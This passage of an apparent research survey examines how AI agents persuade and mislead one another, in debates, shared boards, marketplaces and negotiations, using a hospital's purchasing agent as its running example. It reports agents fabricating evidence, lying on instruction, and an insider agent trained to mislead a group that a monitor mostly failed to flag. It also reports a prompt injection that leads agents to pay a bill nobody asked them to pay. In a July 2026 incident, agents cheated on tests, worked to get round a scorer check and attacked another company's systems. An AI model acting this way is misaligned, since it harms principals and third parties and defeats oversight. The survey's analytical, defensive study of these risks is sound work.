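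More worryingly, such training can teach senders to fabricate evidence more often. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) rewarded senders only for how far the receiver's belief moved. After training, they fabricated evidence more than four times as often per game, and the number of different illegitimate strategies they used per game rose by more than 25%. Because training reinforces what earns reward, the increase suggests that fabricated evidence moved the receivers. The senders also changed in other ways, so the result does not establish how much of the movement came from fabrication.

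### Whether the sender or the receiver matters more

A sender's skill may matter less than the receiver's disposition. *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models* (Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) examined seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The models judged whether short statements were positive or negative, answered yes-or-no commonsense questions, and judged whether remarks were sarcastic, explaining each answer. When two models disagreed, one of them read the other's answer and explanation next to its own and decided again.

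The researchers repeated every step ten times and scored how much more likely the receiver became to give the other model's answer, from 0 (it never switched) to 1 (it always switched). Most scores were above 0.5.

The scores depended more on the receiver than on the sender. Average scores had a standard deviation of 0.19 across receivers and 0.10 across senders. Google's Gemma 3 27B was the easiest to move in all three tasks, with average scores between 0.78 and 0.89. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b averaged only 0.28 as a receiver in the sarcasm task, yet as a sender it moved the others by 0.53 to 0.89. Small models could be as persuasive as large ones, so the size of an unfamiliar agent's model is a poor guide to the risk of listening to it.

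Consistency did not protect against persuasion. In the sarcasm task, Gemma gave the same answer on all ten attempts for about 98% of the texts, yet it was the model most easily persuaded to change its answers. Its consistency reflected a bias towards one label rather than knowledge. It gave that label on every attempt for 92% of the texts, although the two labels were about equally common. Another model's objection may therefore have been a useful correction.

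These scores should therefore not be read as error rates. When two equally accurate models disagree on a yes-or-no question, each is right half the time, so a receiver that always switches loses nothing on average. Laustsen and colleagues report that the exchange improved performance most in the sarcasm task and generally reduced it in the easier task of judging sentiment. A large shift in the sentiment task is concerning only because the receiver was usually right before the exchange.

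Results from Smith and colleagues suggest that the sender can also matter a good deal. They kept GPT-5.4 Mini as the receiver and varied the sender. In one setting, persuasion raised the sender's success rate by 54 percentage points for Gemini 3.1, 46 points for GPT-5.4 and 20 points for Claude Opus 4.6, but had no detectable effect for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In another setting, it raised GPT-5.4's success rate by 38 points but did not raise the rates of Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 or Kimi K2.6.

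The most likely explanation for the disagreement is that the senders had different tasks in the two studies. In the study by Laustsen and colleagues, they only explained answers they had reached on their own. None of them was trying to win, so differences in skill had little chance to appear. Smith and colleagues told their senders to influence the receiver. How much the receiver appears to matter therefore depends partly on the range of senders in the test, and a developer who has tested an agent against one sender has learned little about how it will respond to another.

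The zero effects are also the best evidence against treating all recent models as gullible. GPT-5.4 Mini often gave way in one setting but completely resisted four of the same senders in another, so its susceptibility to persuasion is not a fixed property of the model.

### Judgement that goes unused

A misled agent may be unable to tell a good option from a bad one, or it may have the ability but fail to use it. To separate these explanations, *Under the Influence* asked each model directly how valuable the suggested action was, on a scale from −1 (works completely against the task) to +1 (the best possible step). On average, the models rated the misleading suggestions at −0.47 and the helpful ones at +0.54. Every model rated the helpful suggestions significantly higher.

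So the models could often recognise bad advice when asked to assess it. The researchers conclude that the agents fail because they naively trust the adviser instead of evaluating its suggestions objectively. Their other results lend this some support. Adding a sentence to warn the agents that the advice might be manipulative recovered part of the loss on average, even though it didn't identify the best option. They also cite a 2025 study by Addison Wu and colleagues, in which models took account of a speaker's motives almost ideally in controlled settings but did worse with real online advertisements.

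The conclusion is probably too strong. An average rating of −0.47 does not show that a model would have rejected the suggestions it followed, since its mistakes may be concentrated in the cases it also rated wrongly. Differences between the models also suggest that the conclusion is too strong. Gemini 3.6 Flash separated good from bad advice most sharply, with a gap of 1.53 between its average ratings for the two, and it lost the least to bad advice. Grok 4.5 came second on both measures. The pattern does not hold throughout, because Claude Opus 4.8 had the narrowest gap, 0.65, but only a middling loss. Six models are too few to settle the matter, but ability to judge the options may well account for some of the difference in how much they lost.

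Ability also varied by task. In web navigation, the models rated even the helpful suggestions at only +0.05, perhaps because nearly every site looked dangerous. An agent that sees little difference between its options has more reason to rely on an adviser, and misleading advice did the most damage in web navigation.

An experiment by Laustsen and colleagues suggests that some models resist influence better when their own judgement is already written down. The receiving model normally saw its earlier answer when it reconsidered. Under that condition, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B had an influence score of only 0.13 when it disagreed with Meta's Llama 3.3 70B about sarcasm. When the researchers removed the earlier answer from the text, Qwen's score rose to 0.76. Llama's own score was 0.53 either way. The agents in *Under the Influence* had no earlier answer to refer to, because they received advice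 together with the options.

The same pair of models showed that explanations can help a receiver hold its position as well as persuade it to change. When the researchers removed both models' explanations and left only the answers, Qwen's influence score rose from 0.13 to 0.53, while Llama's fell slightly, from 0.53 to 0.45. Qwen's own explanations had apparently helped it keep to its answers.

### Length and repetition

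A receiver may respond to how a message looks even when it does not evaluate the content. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Rambling?*, tested this with models that write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. The receiver first answered an exam question correctly, and the sender then argued for a wrong answer. The sender succeeded 46.3% of the time when it passed on only its final message, and 65.8% of the time when it also passed on its reasoning.

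The obvious explanation is that reasons persuade. To check it, the researchers replaced the reasoning with other text of the same length.

| What the sender added to its message | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.3% |
| Its own reasoning | 65.8% |
| Meaningless padding | 62.3% |
| Random tokens | 61.6% |
| One concluding sentence, repeated | 70.9% |
| Another model's reasoning on the same question | 32.4% |

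Padding produced about four fifths of the gain that real reasoning did, and repetition produced a larger gain than real reasoning. Padding and repetition contain no evidence about the exam question, so their effect counts as manipulation.

The content of the reasoning still mattered. The sender succeeded less often with reasoning borrowed from another model than with no reasoning, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to flawed or contradictory arguments. Receivers seem to notice contradictions in a message but not a lack of substance. The words they weighted most heavily internally were mostly conclusions and confident phrases, rather than the steps in between. When the researchers hid those words, the sender's success dropped sharply.

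A separate test varied the limit on message length. Longer messages generally worked better, though the gains were uneven and very long messages sometimes added little. This is awkward for the hospital because longer reports also take more work to check.

Senders succeeded less often when the receiving model reasoned at length before deciding. Their success rate was 3.4 points lower when they sent only their final message and 10.4 points lower when they included their reasoning, but most of the effect remained. The correct answer was always option A and the wrong one always option D, so a preference for one position could have shifted all the rates up or down, though it would not easily explain the differences between the kinds of padding. The models date from 2025, and it is unclear whether padding and repetition still persuade the newest ones.

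### Claims of authority

Status can also sway a model in place of evidence. Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues (2026) asked three small models for their views on controversial questions, argued for the opposite view, and asked again after eight unrelated exchanges. Compared with a baseline that used no persuasive tactic, appeals to authority raised the share of lasting changes of view from 52% to 69% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano and from 33% to 44% for Mistral NeMo 12B, but lowered it from 87% to 75% for Llama 3.1 8B.

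Appeals to authority therefore made two models more likely to change their views and the third less likely. They were also not uniquely effective, since appeals to evidence produced rates of 68%, 46% and 81% in the same three models. The baseline rates were high too. Llama changed its view in most cases without any tactic, which suggests that its opinions were not very stable. None of the questions had a correct answer, so none of these changes was an error.

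Claims of authority can do more damage when they concern permission. *Under the Influence* describes an episode from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a security test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to records released by OpenAI, one agent had reasoned that it should not harm real infrastructure. Another agent then wrote "GO" on the agents' shared message board and set a six-minute deadline. The first agent reasoned that "the GO authorization arrived!" and ran unauthorised code.

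The message gave no reason to think that the attack was permitted. Another agent wrote the message, and the deadline was artificial. Still, we can't tell from a single episode whether the apparent authorisation, the deadline or the first agent's own drive to complete its task mattered most.

### Training that rewards agreement

*Under the Influence* suggests that naive trust comes from how companies finish training their models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. People often like answers that agree with them, so this training can produce sycophancy, a tendency to go along with the user even when the user is wrong. A sycophantic model may also go along with another agent's suggestions, especially since it receives the user's messages and the agent's in the same stream of text.

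The explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it. A test would compare one model before and after this training, or compare copies trained by raters who rewarded agreement to different degrees. Without such a comparison, other explanations remain possible. For example, a model might learn to follow suggestions just by learning to predict text, since most advice in ordinary text is sincere.

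Some evidence also fits poorly with the idea that models generally defer to each other. Laustsen and colleagues found that receivers sometimes moved away from the other model's answer and became more committed to their own. This happened in about 15% of cases in the sarcasm task, 12% in the commonsense task and 7% in the sentiment task, and in more than 40% for some pairs of models. The effect was strongest in Qwen 2.5 72B. Smaller senders generally produced a stronger effect, perhaps because receivers treated the senders' weak explanations as a reason to keep their own answers.

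In another experiment, the researchers swapped the labels on the two answers, so that Llama 3.3 70B read gpt-oss-20b's answer as its own earlier one and its own as another agent's. Llama's influence score fell from 0.58 to 0.43, whereas it should have stayed the same if Llama were simply deferring to the other agent. With the same swap, gpt-oss-20b's score rose from 0.11 to 0.39. Both models leaned towards gpt-oss-20b's explanation, whichever agent it was attributed to.

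These two models responded more to the message's content than to its source. That helps them if the better explanation is usually the correct one, but it offers little protection against a sender that has practised writing convincing explanations for false claims.

### Why success rates differ so much between tests

Persuasion rates depend heavily on how experimenters set up the receiver. *A Thousand Faces* (2026) introduces a benchmark (a standard set of test cases) whose receivers are simulated characters with their own past experiences. Using one persuasive strategy, GPT-5 nano succeeded 82% to 89% of the time on three other benchmarks but 49% on this one. Using a different strategy, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B succeeded 72% to 93% of the time on the other three but 6% on this one.

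Each benchmark followed its own procedure, so the comparison cannot show which feature made the difference. It does show that no single rate measures how persuadable language models are in general. A receiver with no history and nothing at stake may agree because it has no reason to refuse. The purchasing agent has a budget, a specification and perhaps a record of the supplier's earlier deliveries, all of which could make it harder to persuade.

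Other differences could instead make agents easier to persuade in deployment than in these experiments. Laustsen and colleagues allowed one exchange, while a supplier's agent can return as often as the hospital lets it. In the main tests of *Under the Influence*, the sender had not trained against the receiver. In a realistic deployment, the receiver might have better evidence but face a more determined sender, and no study here varies both. The experiments also impose no real losses, so they cannot show whether an agent would check more carefully before signing a contract it cannot undo.

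### Stated views and later actions

Many studies of persuasion ask a model what it thinks before and after a message. For an agent, the actions that follow matter most, and Jeong and colleagues examined whether changes in an agent's stated views predict changes in its actions. They persuaded agents to change their position on a controversial topic, such as online privacy, and then gave them an unrelated job, either writing a program or researching a question on the web and reporting on it. A comparison group had a conversation with the same structure but neutral content.

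The persuaded agents worked differently, even though the argument had nothing to do with their tasks. In web research, they took 56% longer than a baseline and visited 16.3% more websites. In programming tasks, they finished faster and made larger revisions. But the agents that were more easily talked out of their stated views did not reliably change their behaviour more.

Testing only an agent's stated opinions can therefore miss changes in its behaviour. An agent may also readily say it agrees but carry on working much as before. The measures that changed in this study do not show whether the work got better or worse, since an agent that visits more websites may be more thorough or merely less focused. The main experiments also used GPT-4.1 nano, a small model whose developer has long since released more capable ones.

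## What changes when many agents influence one another?

A hospital group might use five copies of its purchasing agent, instead of one, to choose a pump, hoping that the others will catch any one copy's mistake. All five have the same principal, so none has a reason to mislead the others. But if a false claim misleads one copy, that copy can pass it on to the rest.

Developers often combine agents through multi-agent debate. Each agent first answers the question alone, then reads the other agents' answers and reasons and writes a revised answer. The group may repeat this second step for several rounds. At the end, the agents vote, or an additional agent, called an orchestrator, reads the final answers and decides. The agents are not assigned sides, unlike opposed advocates debating before a judge. The simplest alternative is to skip the conversation and count the first answers as votes.

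### Five voters

Suppose each of the five agents picks the better of two pumps 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right when at least three agents are right, which happens with probability 0.7⁵ + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3², or about 84%. The vote is more accurate than any single agent because it is wrong only when at least three agents err at once.

If two of the five agents copy a third, those three votes always agree and form a majority, so the group is right 70% of the time, however well the other two judge. If the other four all copy one agent, accuracy stays at 70%, but the mistakes look much better supported, because the group is unanimously wrong 30% of the time, compared with 0.2% for independent voters.

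Agents can talk without simply copying one another, so the group's accuracy depends on whether right answers spread more easily than wrong ones. If one agent with the right answer could always convince the rest, the group would fail only when all five started out wrong, and it would be right 99.8% of the time. If one agent with the wrong answer could always convince the rest, the group would succeed only when all five started out right, which happens 17% of the time. A real group falls somewhere between these figures.

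Voting can also fail, because it amplifies whatever most of the agents believe. If a misleading report cuts each agent's accuracy to 40%, a majority of five is right only 32% of the time.

### How much independence survives a conversation

In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) had three copies of a small open-weight model debate questions about knowledge, morality and safety for three rounds. In a comparison run, the copies reconsidered their answers just as often but never saw one another's. The researchers tested three models this way. For two of them, debate was about one percentage point more accurate than a vote on the first answers, and for the third the gain was too small to distinguish from zero. But with every model, all three copies agreed on a wrong answer more often after debate than after reconsidering alone, by 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points.

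The paper expresses this dependence as an effective number of voters. If *ρ* is the correlation between one agent being right and another being right, three agents are equivalent to 3/(1 + 2*ρ*) independent voters, which is three when *ρ* is 0 and one when *ρ* is 1. On questions where the agents disagreed at the start, twelve rounds of debate reduced the three agents to the equivalent of 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters, while twelve rounds of reflection left the equivalent of 1.70 to 2.10.

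Losing independence did not make these groups less accurate, because debate mostly confirmed the first vote. When a 2–1 split ended in unanimity, the original majority's answer won 73% to 83% of the time. The danger is treating that unanimity as new evidence. Suppose two pumps are equally likely to be the better one and each agent is right 70% of the time. Three independent votes for the same pump then justify about 93% confidence, while a 2–1 split justifies only 70%. If the agents go from a split to unanimity without adding any new information, the justified confidence is still 70%. A hospital that sees only the final count will be overconfident, so it should record the votes before the agents start talking.

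### When some members have read something false

Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026), in *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, studied cooperative groups in which no agent was trying to deceive, but some had read a false passage pointing to a wrong answer. A relevant false passage lowered a single agent's accuracy by 12 to 43 points, while irrelevant or empty text of similar length usually lowered it by at most 6 points.

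The researchers then gave the passage to one, two or all three members of a group. They compared each debate with a plain vote among three separate answers from the same model, with the passage shown for the same number of answers. Without this comparison, debate would look more robust than it is, because two agents that haven't seen the passage can outvote a misinformed one without any discussion.

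With one misinformed agent, debate was never significantly better than the plain vote. On moral questions it was worse for all three models tested, by 7 to 12 points when the debate ended in a vote. The misinformed agent sometimes persuaded another agent whose vote would otherwise have defeated it. Debate helped by up to 24 points when two or three agents had read the passage. GLM-4.7-Flash and gpt-oss-120b gained on all three kinds of question, but Llama 3.3 70B gained only on some and did worse on commonsense questions.

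Discussion helped even when every agent had read the same falsehood, probably because some of them still held the right answer and could argue for it. The passages did not always work, since in groups with one misinformed agent, that agent gave the intended wrong answer in only 30% to 64% of its first turns. The fully misinformed groups recovered only partially, ending 16 to 45 points below a single agent that had never seen the passage.

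Wrong answers spread because misinformed agents disagreed with other agents much more often, and because of when they spoke. When an uninformed agent disagreed with a misinformed one, it switched its answer no more often than when it disagreed with another uninformed agent. Other agents adopted a misinformed agent's answer in 24% to 62% of cases when it spoke last, but in at most 17% when it spoke first. Some of the debates used the last speaker's answer as the group's decision, so a misinformed agent that spoke last could decide the outcome.

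If the hospital's five agents consult different sources, a false report will probably reach only a minority of them. A plain vote then protects the hospital at least as well as a debate and uses far fewer tokens (in these tests, 900 to 4,800 per question rather than 10,000 to 50,000). If all five agents read the same supplier's brochure, a false claim in it reaches all of them, and a vote offers little protection. Becker and colleagues ran the debates only on machine-written passages that two other models had judged misleading, so ordinary errors would probably do less damage.

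### When no agent knows the whole story

Voting on first answers doesn't help if no agent knows enough to answer. Yan, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *When Truth Is Distributed*, built such a task from 120 short stories in which characters move an object, such as a turnip, from one container to another. Each agent in a group of five saw only some of the moves, but together they had enough information to work out the right container. Before they communicated, over three quarters of their answers were "unknown", and no group had a majority for the right container.

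Two of the five agents had seen the final move. When everyone was honest, at least three of the four agents other than the key witness found the right container in 72.5% of runs. When the key witness lied, that fell to 14.2%. The agents ran on GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro or Grok 4.5. Grok 4.5 did best in the honest groups and worst in the deceived ones, so skill at pooling honest evidence did not protect against a lie.

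The second witness told the truth throughout, and the others cited both witnesses about equally often. But by the end, 70.7% of the others' statements endorsed the false account and only 25.4% endorsed the true one.

The lie continued to mislead the group after the liar had left. In a further test with GPT-5.5, the key witness left before the discussion began. The other four agents found the truth in 93 of the 120 stories when the witness gave no evidence, but in only 37 when it gave false testimony before leaving. The honest agents repeated the false account to one another.

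About 85% of the final gap between honest and deceived groups came from reading the testimony, before any discussion began. Three rounds of discussion then pushed each group further in the direction it was already leaning, so honest groups found the truth more often and deceived groups settled on the wrong container more often.

These groups may have been less gullible than they look from the figures. In a third of the stories, the liar invented one more move after the real last one. An honest witness who saw the turnip go into a box and then left cannot rule out that somebody moved it again, so a careful reader with no reason to expect lies might accept both the witness's account and the liar's. Inventing a later move was the most damaging kind of lie. Groups recovered the truth most often when the liar passed off an old report as a recent one.

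Adding three outsiders with no evidence of their own to the discussion made the groups more cautious but no better at finding the truth. Majorities for the wrong container fell by 90%, but majorities for the right one fell too. That caution suits a hospital that can postpone a purchase, but not one that needs pumps today.

### Winning the vote without winning the argument

*MADBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested groups of five agents, up to three of which worked for an attacker. When three compromised agents pushed the same wrong answer, the orchestrator's final answer became wrong on 28.3% of the questions that the group had answered correctly without an attack. Yet at most 3.26% of the honest agents that began with the right answer switched to a wrong one. These percentages are consistent with 15 of 53 questions and three of 92 honest agents, so neither estimate is precise.

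The two figures are compatible because the attackers held a majority from the start and could win without convincing anybody. A simple vote would have given them every question on which they stuck to their answer, so the orchestrator got most of the decisions right by weighing the evidence. Three compromised agents that each chose their own wrong answer did less damage, at 11.3%.

An honest agent can also abandon a correct answer without adopting the wrong one. On a question about the highest-grossing film, both honest agents began with the right answer, *Avatar*. After three other agents insisted on *Avengers: Endgame*, one honest agent changed its answer to "inconclusive" and the other to "ambiguous". The orchestrator then chose the three agents' answer, citing their agreement.

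These groups ran on GPT-4o, an old model, and debated for only one round, though more rounds made little difference. With GPT-6 Astra in every role, the share of spoiled answers fell from 28.3% to 3.3%. That may be because newer models are harder to fool, but the compromised agents also ran on the newer model and may have lied less readily.

Agents that debated were better at resisting wrong answers than wrong actions. In one task, the user asked only for a change of address, and a planted instruction led the agents to open an unrelated bill. At first, two agents recommended paying it and three did not. After one round of debate, all five recommended paying, and the orchestrator sent the money. A single agent that read the same bill only changed the address.

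A more skilful attacker can also convert honest agents. *Persuasion from Within* (Ju, Sun and colleagues, 2026) placed one insider among three honest agents running on Qwen3.5-9B. The insider had practised its arguments on a model trained to imitate them. It cut the group's accuracy on exam questions from 69% to 25%, while the strongest earlier attack cut it to 43%. The researchers excluded the insider's own vote from these figures. A language model that monitored the debates flagged this insider in 13% of them and the earlier attacker in 59%.

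| Experiment | Who misleads | Can an honest agent answer alone? | Whose answer counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Becker and colleagues | One to three of three, sincerely | Usually | All the agents, by vote, or the last speaker |
| Yan and colleagues | One of five, lying | Almost never | The other four agents |
| Liu and colleagues | Up to three of five, lying on instruction | Often | The orchestrator |
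| Ju and colleagues | One of four, trained to persuade | Often | The three honest agents |

The 3.26% figure therefore shows that GPT-4o agents prompted to lie rarely converted agents that could already answer the question. It is not an upper limit on persuasion in groups. Ju and colleagues exceeded it with a trained attacker, though against a small model, and Yan and colleagues saw much larger effects when the honest agents depended on the liar for part of the evidence. For the hospital, the most useful question is probably whether each agent could have reached the answer without the others. If so, a vote taken before discussion protects the decision from a misled minority. Otherwise, the agents have to talk, and the hospital needs a second source for any fact that only one of them reports.

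### Agents that never change their minds

A liar and a sincere but immovable colleague affect a group in much the same way, because neither responds to the others. A simple model shows how much influence this can give them. Suppose four agents each think there is an 80% chance that a pump is safe, while a fifth says 20% and never changes its estimate. In each round, the four replace their estimate with the average of all five. After one round they are at 68%, after four rounds at 45%, and they eventually converge on the fifth agent's 20%, even though it has offered no evidence.

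It wins because the others gradually discard what they knew at the start. If each of the four instead gives half its weight to its original estimate and half to the group's average, they settle at 70%. Laustsen and colleagues found that one model held out much better when it could see its earlier answer, which is consistent with this.

Stubbornness can also help a group. If one of the four honest agents refuses to move from 80%, the remaining three settle at 50%, midway between the two immovable agents, instead of moving to 20%. The group can't tell from stubbornness alone which of the two to believe. It needs the evidence behind each estimate, or a record of how often each agent has been right.

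A lone dissenter often loses a short debate between language models, which do not simply average their views. Batra and colleagues found that the original majority usually prevailed, and the groups in Becker and colleagues' experiment converged over several turns without drifting towards the wrong answer. An agent that refuses to settle can still prevent a decision. In a game where three honest agents tried to meet at one point on a line, the insider trained by Ju and colleagues reduced the share of games that ended in agreement from 46% to 14%.

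### Following what others do

Agents sometimes respond to others holding a view before they have worked through the reasons for it. Batra and colleagues interrupted agents that were about to change their answer, just after they had read their peers' messages and before they had written any reasoning. In 49% to 65% of cases, depending on the model, the agent already gave the answer it would end up with, compared with 13% to 35% when agents changed their minds while reflecting alone. The reasoning an agent writes after reading its peers may therefore often justify a decision it has already made, so an overseer should not assume that the stated reasons caused the change.

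The agents still responded to their colleagues' reasons, not just to how many colleagues gave each answer. In the model the researchers examined most closely, reading only the others' reasoning moved an agent about twice as far as reading only their answers.

Agents can also adopt other agents' views of what their task includes. When the agents in Liu and colleagues' study opened the unrelated bill, one first wrote that its task was still to update the address. After reading what the others had written, it called both the update and the payment essential, though the user had never asked for a payment.

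A person joining a new workplace can reasonably judge what the employer allows by what colleagues do. Colleagues' behaviour is much weaker evidence for an agent working among copies of the same model, because they may all have misread the task in the same way. And if only the principal can permit an action, an agent doesn't have permission just because its colleagues are doing it.

### The July 2026 incident

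The "GO" message described earlier came from an incident in which agents undergoing a security test at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the incident with a researcher from Redwood Research. Its report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), reconstructs how the agents influenced one another. OpenAI had intended the agents to work separately, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared board, and about 700 joined the attack.

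The agents' messages clearly affected one another's behaviour. One agent acted as coordinator and, while active, sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Of 30 agents that METR sampled at random, nine had received work that traced back to it. Some agents risked their own tasks by running experiments to gather information for the group.

A false belief also spread through the board without any agent needing to lie, as in the experiment with misinformed colleagues. The agents had found an illegitimate way to produce the answers to their tasks, but they thought the automated scorer would check their records and disqualify them for it. The agent that founded the board passed this warning to the future coordinator, which then directed hundreds of agents to work on getting round the supposed check. METR's understanding is that OpenAI had never implemented it. The attack on Hugging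 Face grew out of this work and seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked.

Shared goals, more than persuasion, explain why the agents were willing to take part. Most of the agents that found the board had mistakenly been given impossible tasks and were already looking for ways to cheat. They all wanted the scorer to pass them, and another agent's plan helped them pursue that. OpenAI's technical report likewise describes the models' actions as a by-product of trying to solve the test. It attributes much of the activity to a single internal research model, so many of the agents also had the same dispositions.

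Persuasion explains more about the form the cheating took. Agents joined the attack although they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks, and a wish to pass a test does not by itself lead hundreds of agents to the same outside company. Researchers could test the two explanations by giving the same models the same impossible tasks without a board and counting how many tried anything similar. Whichever explanation matters more, a filter for deceptive messages would probably have caught little, because the agents mostly seem to have told one another what they believed.

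## Which deployments are most exposed?

How much a deployment can lose from other agents' messages depends on its surroundings as well as on the senders' honesty. The agents in the July 2026 incident attacked another company's systems even though they mostly told one another what they believed. But a customer who lies to a refund agent does little damage if the agent can pay out no more than $20. Six questions, based on the ways a message can make a decision worse, cover most of the differences between deployments. A "yes" to any of them means more exposure.

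- Do the sender's interests diverge from those of the receiver's principal? A sender with other interests can gain by misleading the receiver.
- Can anyone send? A hospital can learn how honest its ten regular suppliers are, but it knows little about strangers, who can return under a new name after a lie comes to light.
- Is checking expensive? A receiver that can't afford to check a claim has to ignore it or judge it by appearances.
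- Is the action hard to reverse? Nobody can take back a dose of a drug.
- Does the agent act without a person's approval? Someone who knows the hospital may notice an odd purchase.
- Do many receivers share one model? If so, a message that misleads one of them will probably mislead others.

A rough formula shows how the answers combine. Suppose an agent makes *N* decisions a year and receives a misleading message in a share *m* of them. The message changes a good decision with probability *s*, and with probability *u* nobody notices the error until it is too late. If each such error costs *L*, the expected yearly loss is *N* × *m* × *s* × *u* × *L*. With 1,000 small orders a year, *m* at 5%, *s* and *u* at 50% and a cost of $200 per error, the hospital can expect to lose $2,500 a year. For a single contract for 400 pumps, with the same probabilities and $1 million at stake, the expected loss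 is $12,500.

Because the factors multiply, one strong protection can make up for several weaknesses. The refund agent can accept messages from any stranger because its $20 limit keeps *L* small. But the factors also affect one another. Deceptive senders seek out targets where they can gain more, so a larger *L* tends to bring a larger *m*.

Sharing a model gives senders a reason to invest in persuading it, though it does not by itself change one hospital's expected loss. Suppose a seller spends $50,000 training an agent to persuade one popular model, 30% of its attempts succeed, and each success earns $2,000. The training pays for itself once 84 hospitals use that model, and few sellers would spend as much to persuade a single hospital. Choosing an unusual model gives only limited protection, since the sender that practised on Qwen3-14B also persuaded other models.

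### Buying and selling

As of late 2025, AI agents that shopped or sold mostly dealt with people, not with other agents. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of OpenAI's Operator, which browses websites for a shopper, and Amazon's Rufus, which answers shoppers' questions for a business. To study what happens when both sides use agents, the paper uses a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which up to 100 customers' agents dealt with 300 businesses' agents. Each customer wanted particular dishes from a restaurant or particular work from a contractor, plus one or two features such as live music. The customers' agents had to ask the businesses' agents for details before paying.

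Talking to sellers helped the commercial models serve customers. Even with an imperfect search tool, they did better than a rule that picked the cheapest business with the right items without information about the other features. An agent that ignored what sellers said would lose this benefit.

The researchers then added fake awards and reviews, alarming claims about competitors, or prompt injections to some businesses' descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted the manipulation. GPT-4o and two small open-weight models paid the manipulative businesses more, and prompt injections often led them to send all their payments to those businesses.

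These results look much better than those of *Under the Influence*, in which newer models lost heavily to a misleading adviser. The quality of the messages probably explains much of the difference. The manipulative businesses used crude text in a fixed description, whereas the adviser tailored each message to the decision. A real supplier's agent could also tailor its messages.

A seller may not need to lie. Agents in the simulated market accepted the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time and rarely accepted the third. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which resisted false claims best, took the first offer every time in some tests. This doesn't harm the customer when the offers are equally good, but Bansal and colleagues argue that it makes agents miss better offers that arrive later. If the hospital's agent behaved this way, a supplier could win the order by replying fastest.

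Having more sellers did not help either. When the search tool returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers' total gains fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (on its lowest reasoning setting) and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers suspect that conversations with unsuitable businesses cluttered the text the agents were working from and led to poor early offers, which the agents accepted.

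Wording can also change what agents buy, even without false claims. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) showed shopping agents a mock web page with eight real products of one kind, such as staplers or washing machines, and asked them to pick one for a typical person. A seller's agent, instructed not to invent features, then rewrote one product's description, and the shopping agents chose again. The product's share of 200 purchases rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4, 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. The change was not statistically significant in three quarters of the combinations of product and model. A few products gained much more than the average, including a mousepad and a phone cover that each rose by more than 20 points.

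A larger share does not mean that the agents chose worse, because a page of eight staplers has no single right answer. Another test had a right answer because the listings were identical except that one cost slightly less, and GPT-4.1 failed to choose the cheapest about 9% of the time.

The marketplace is also a sender, and it may earn a commission on what the agent buys. Allouah and colleagues gave products an "Overall Pick" badge at random. For a product that an agent would otherwise choose 10% of the time, the badge raised the rate to between 20% and 43%, depending on the model. When a product moved from the bottom row of the page to the top, its seller could roughly double the price and Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 would still choose it as often. Telling the agents to ignore position did little to change its effect.

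The same experiments show how updating a shared model can shift purchases across a whole market. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, purchases shifted substantially between products, and the model's bias towards the bottom row switched to the top row. Every shopper using that model would have changed habits at once, even though no seller had done anything. The exact figures for these 2025 models are therefore a poor guide to current ones.

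In September 2025, OpenAI announced Instant Checkout, which lets people buy products inside ChatGPT, so part of this is already real. A mistake in buying a phone cover costs a few dollars, and the customer can usually return the cover. The hospital's pump contract is much more exposed because it costs more, takes longer to check and may be final.

### Negotiating over a meeting

Smith and colleagues simulated a smaller negotiation, in which two agents had to schedule a meeting between their users. The sender scored 1 if the meeting fell in its user's preferred slot, 0.5 if it fell in another acceptable slot, and 0 if the time was inconvenient for its user or the agents never agreed. When the researchers told the sender to negotiate fairly, it got the preferred slot in 2.7% of runs.

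When told to deceive, the sender got that slot in 69.7% of runs, and its average score rose by about 0.28. When told to persuade, it got the slot in 36.3% of runs, but 34.9% ended without a meeting. Its average score hardly moved because these failures offset the gains. If every other run ended in an acceptable slot, worth 0.5, the average would be about 0.51 for both fair negotiation (0.027 + 0.5 × 0.973) and persuasion (0.363 + 0.5 × 0.288). Threats led to even more breakdowns (44.7%), though those negotiations also had a tighter length limit.

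Talks under persuasion broke down most often when the receiver was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which offered a compromise that the sender turned down. This firmness protects the receiver's user from a bad time slot, but it can leave both users without a meeting. Deception caused fewer breakdowns, probably because a receiver that treats a false constraint as real has an apparent reason to give way.

The scores measure what the sender gained, not what the receiver's user lost, and a meeting is easy to move. The hospital would be in a similar but more dangerous position if a supplier's agent claimed that its factory could not deliver before June. The hospital can't inspect the factory's schedule, and it can't easily leave a contract it signed because of the claim.

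### Agents with one owner

An organisation can remove most conflicts of interest by letting its agents read messages only from one another, but this isn't always enough. In another simulation by Smith and colleagues, two agents worked on the same machine-learning problem and shared a forum, a leaderboard and a workspace. The researchers gave one agent the hidden aim of drawing the other into an unproductive line of research. As a result, the share of runs in which the other agent changed direction rose by 21 percentage points.

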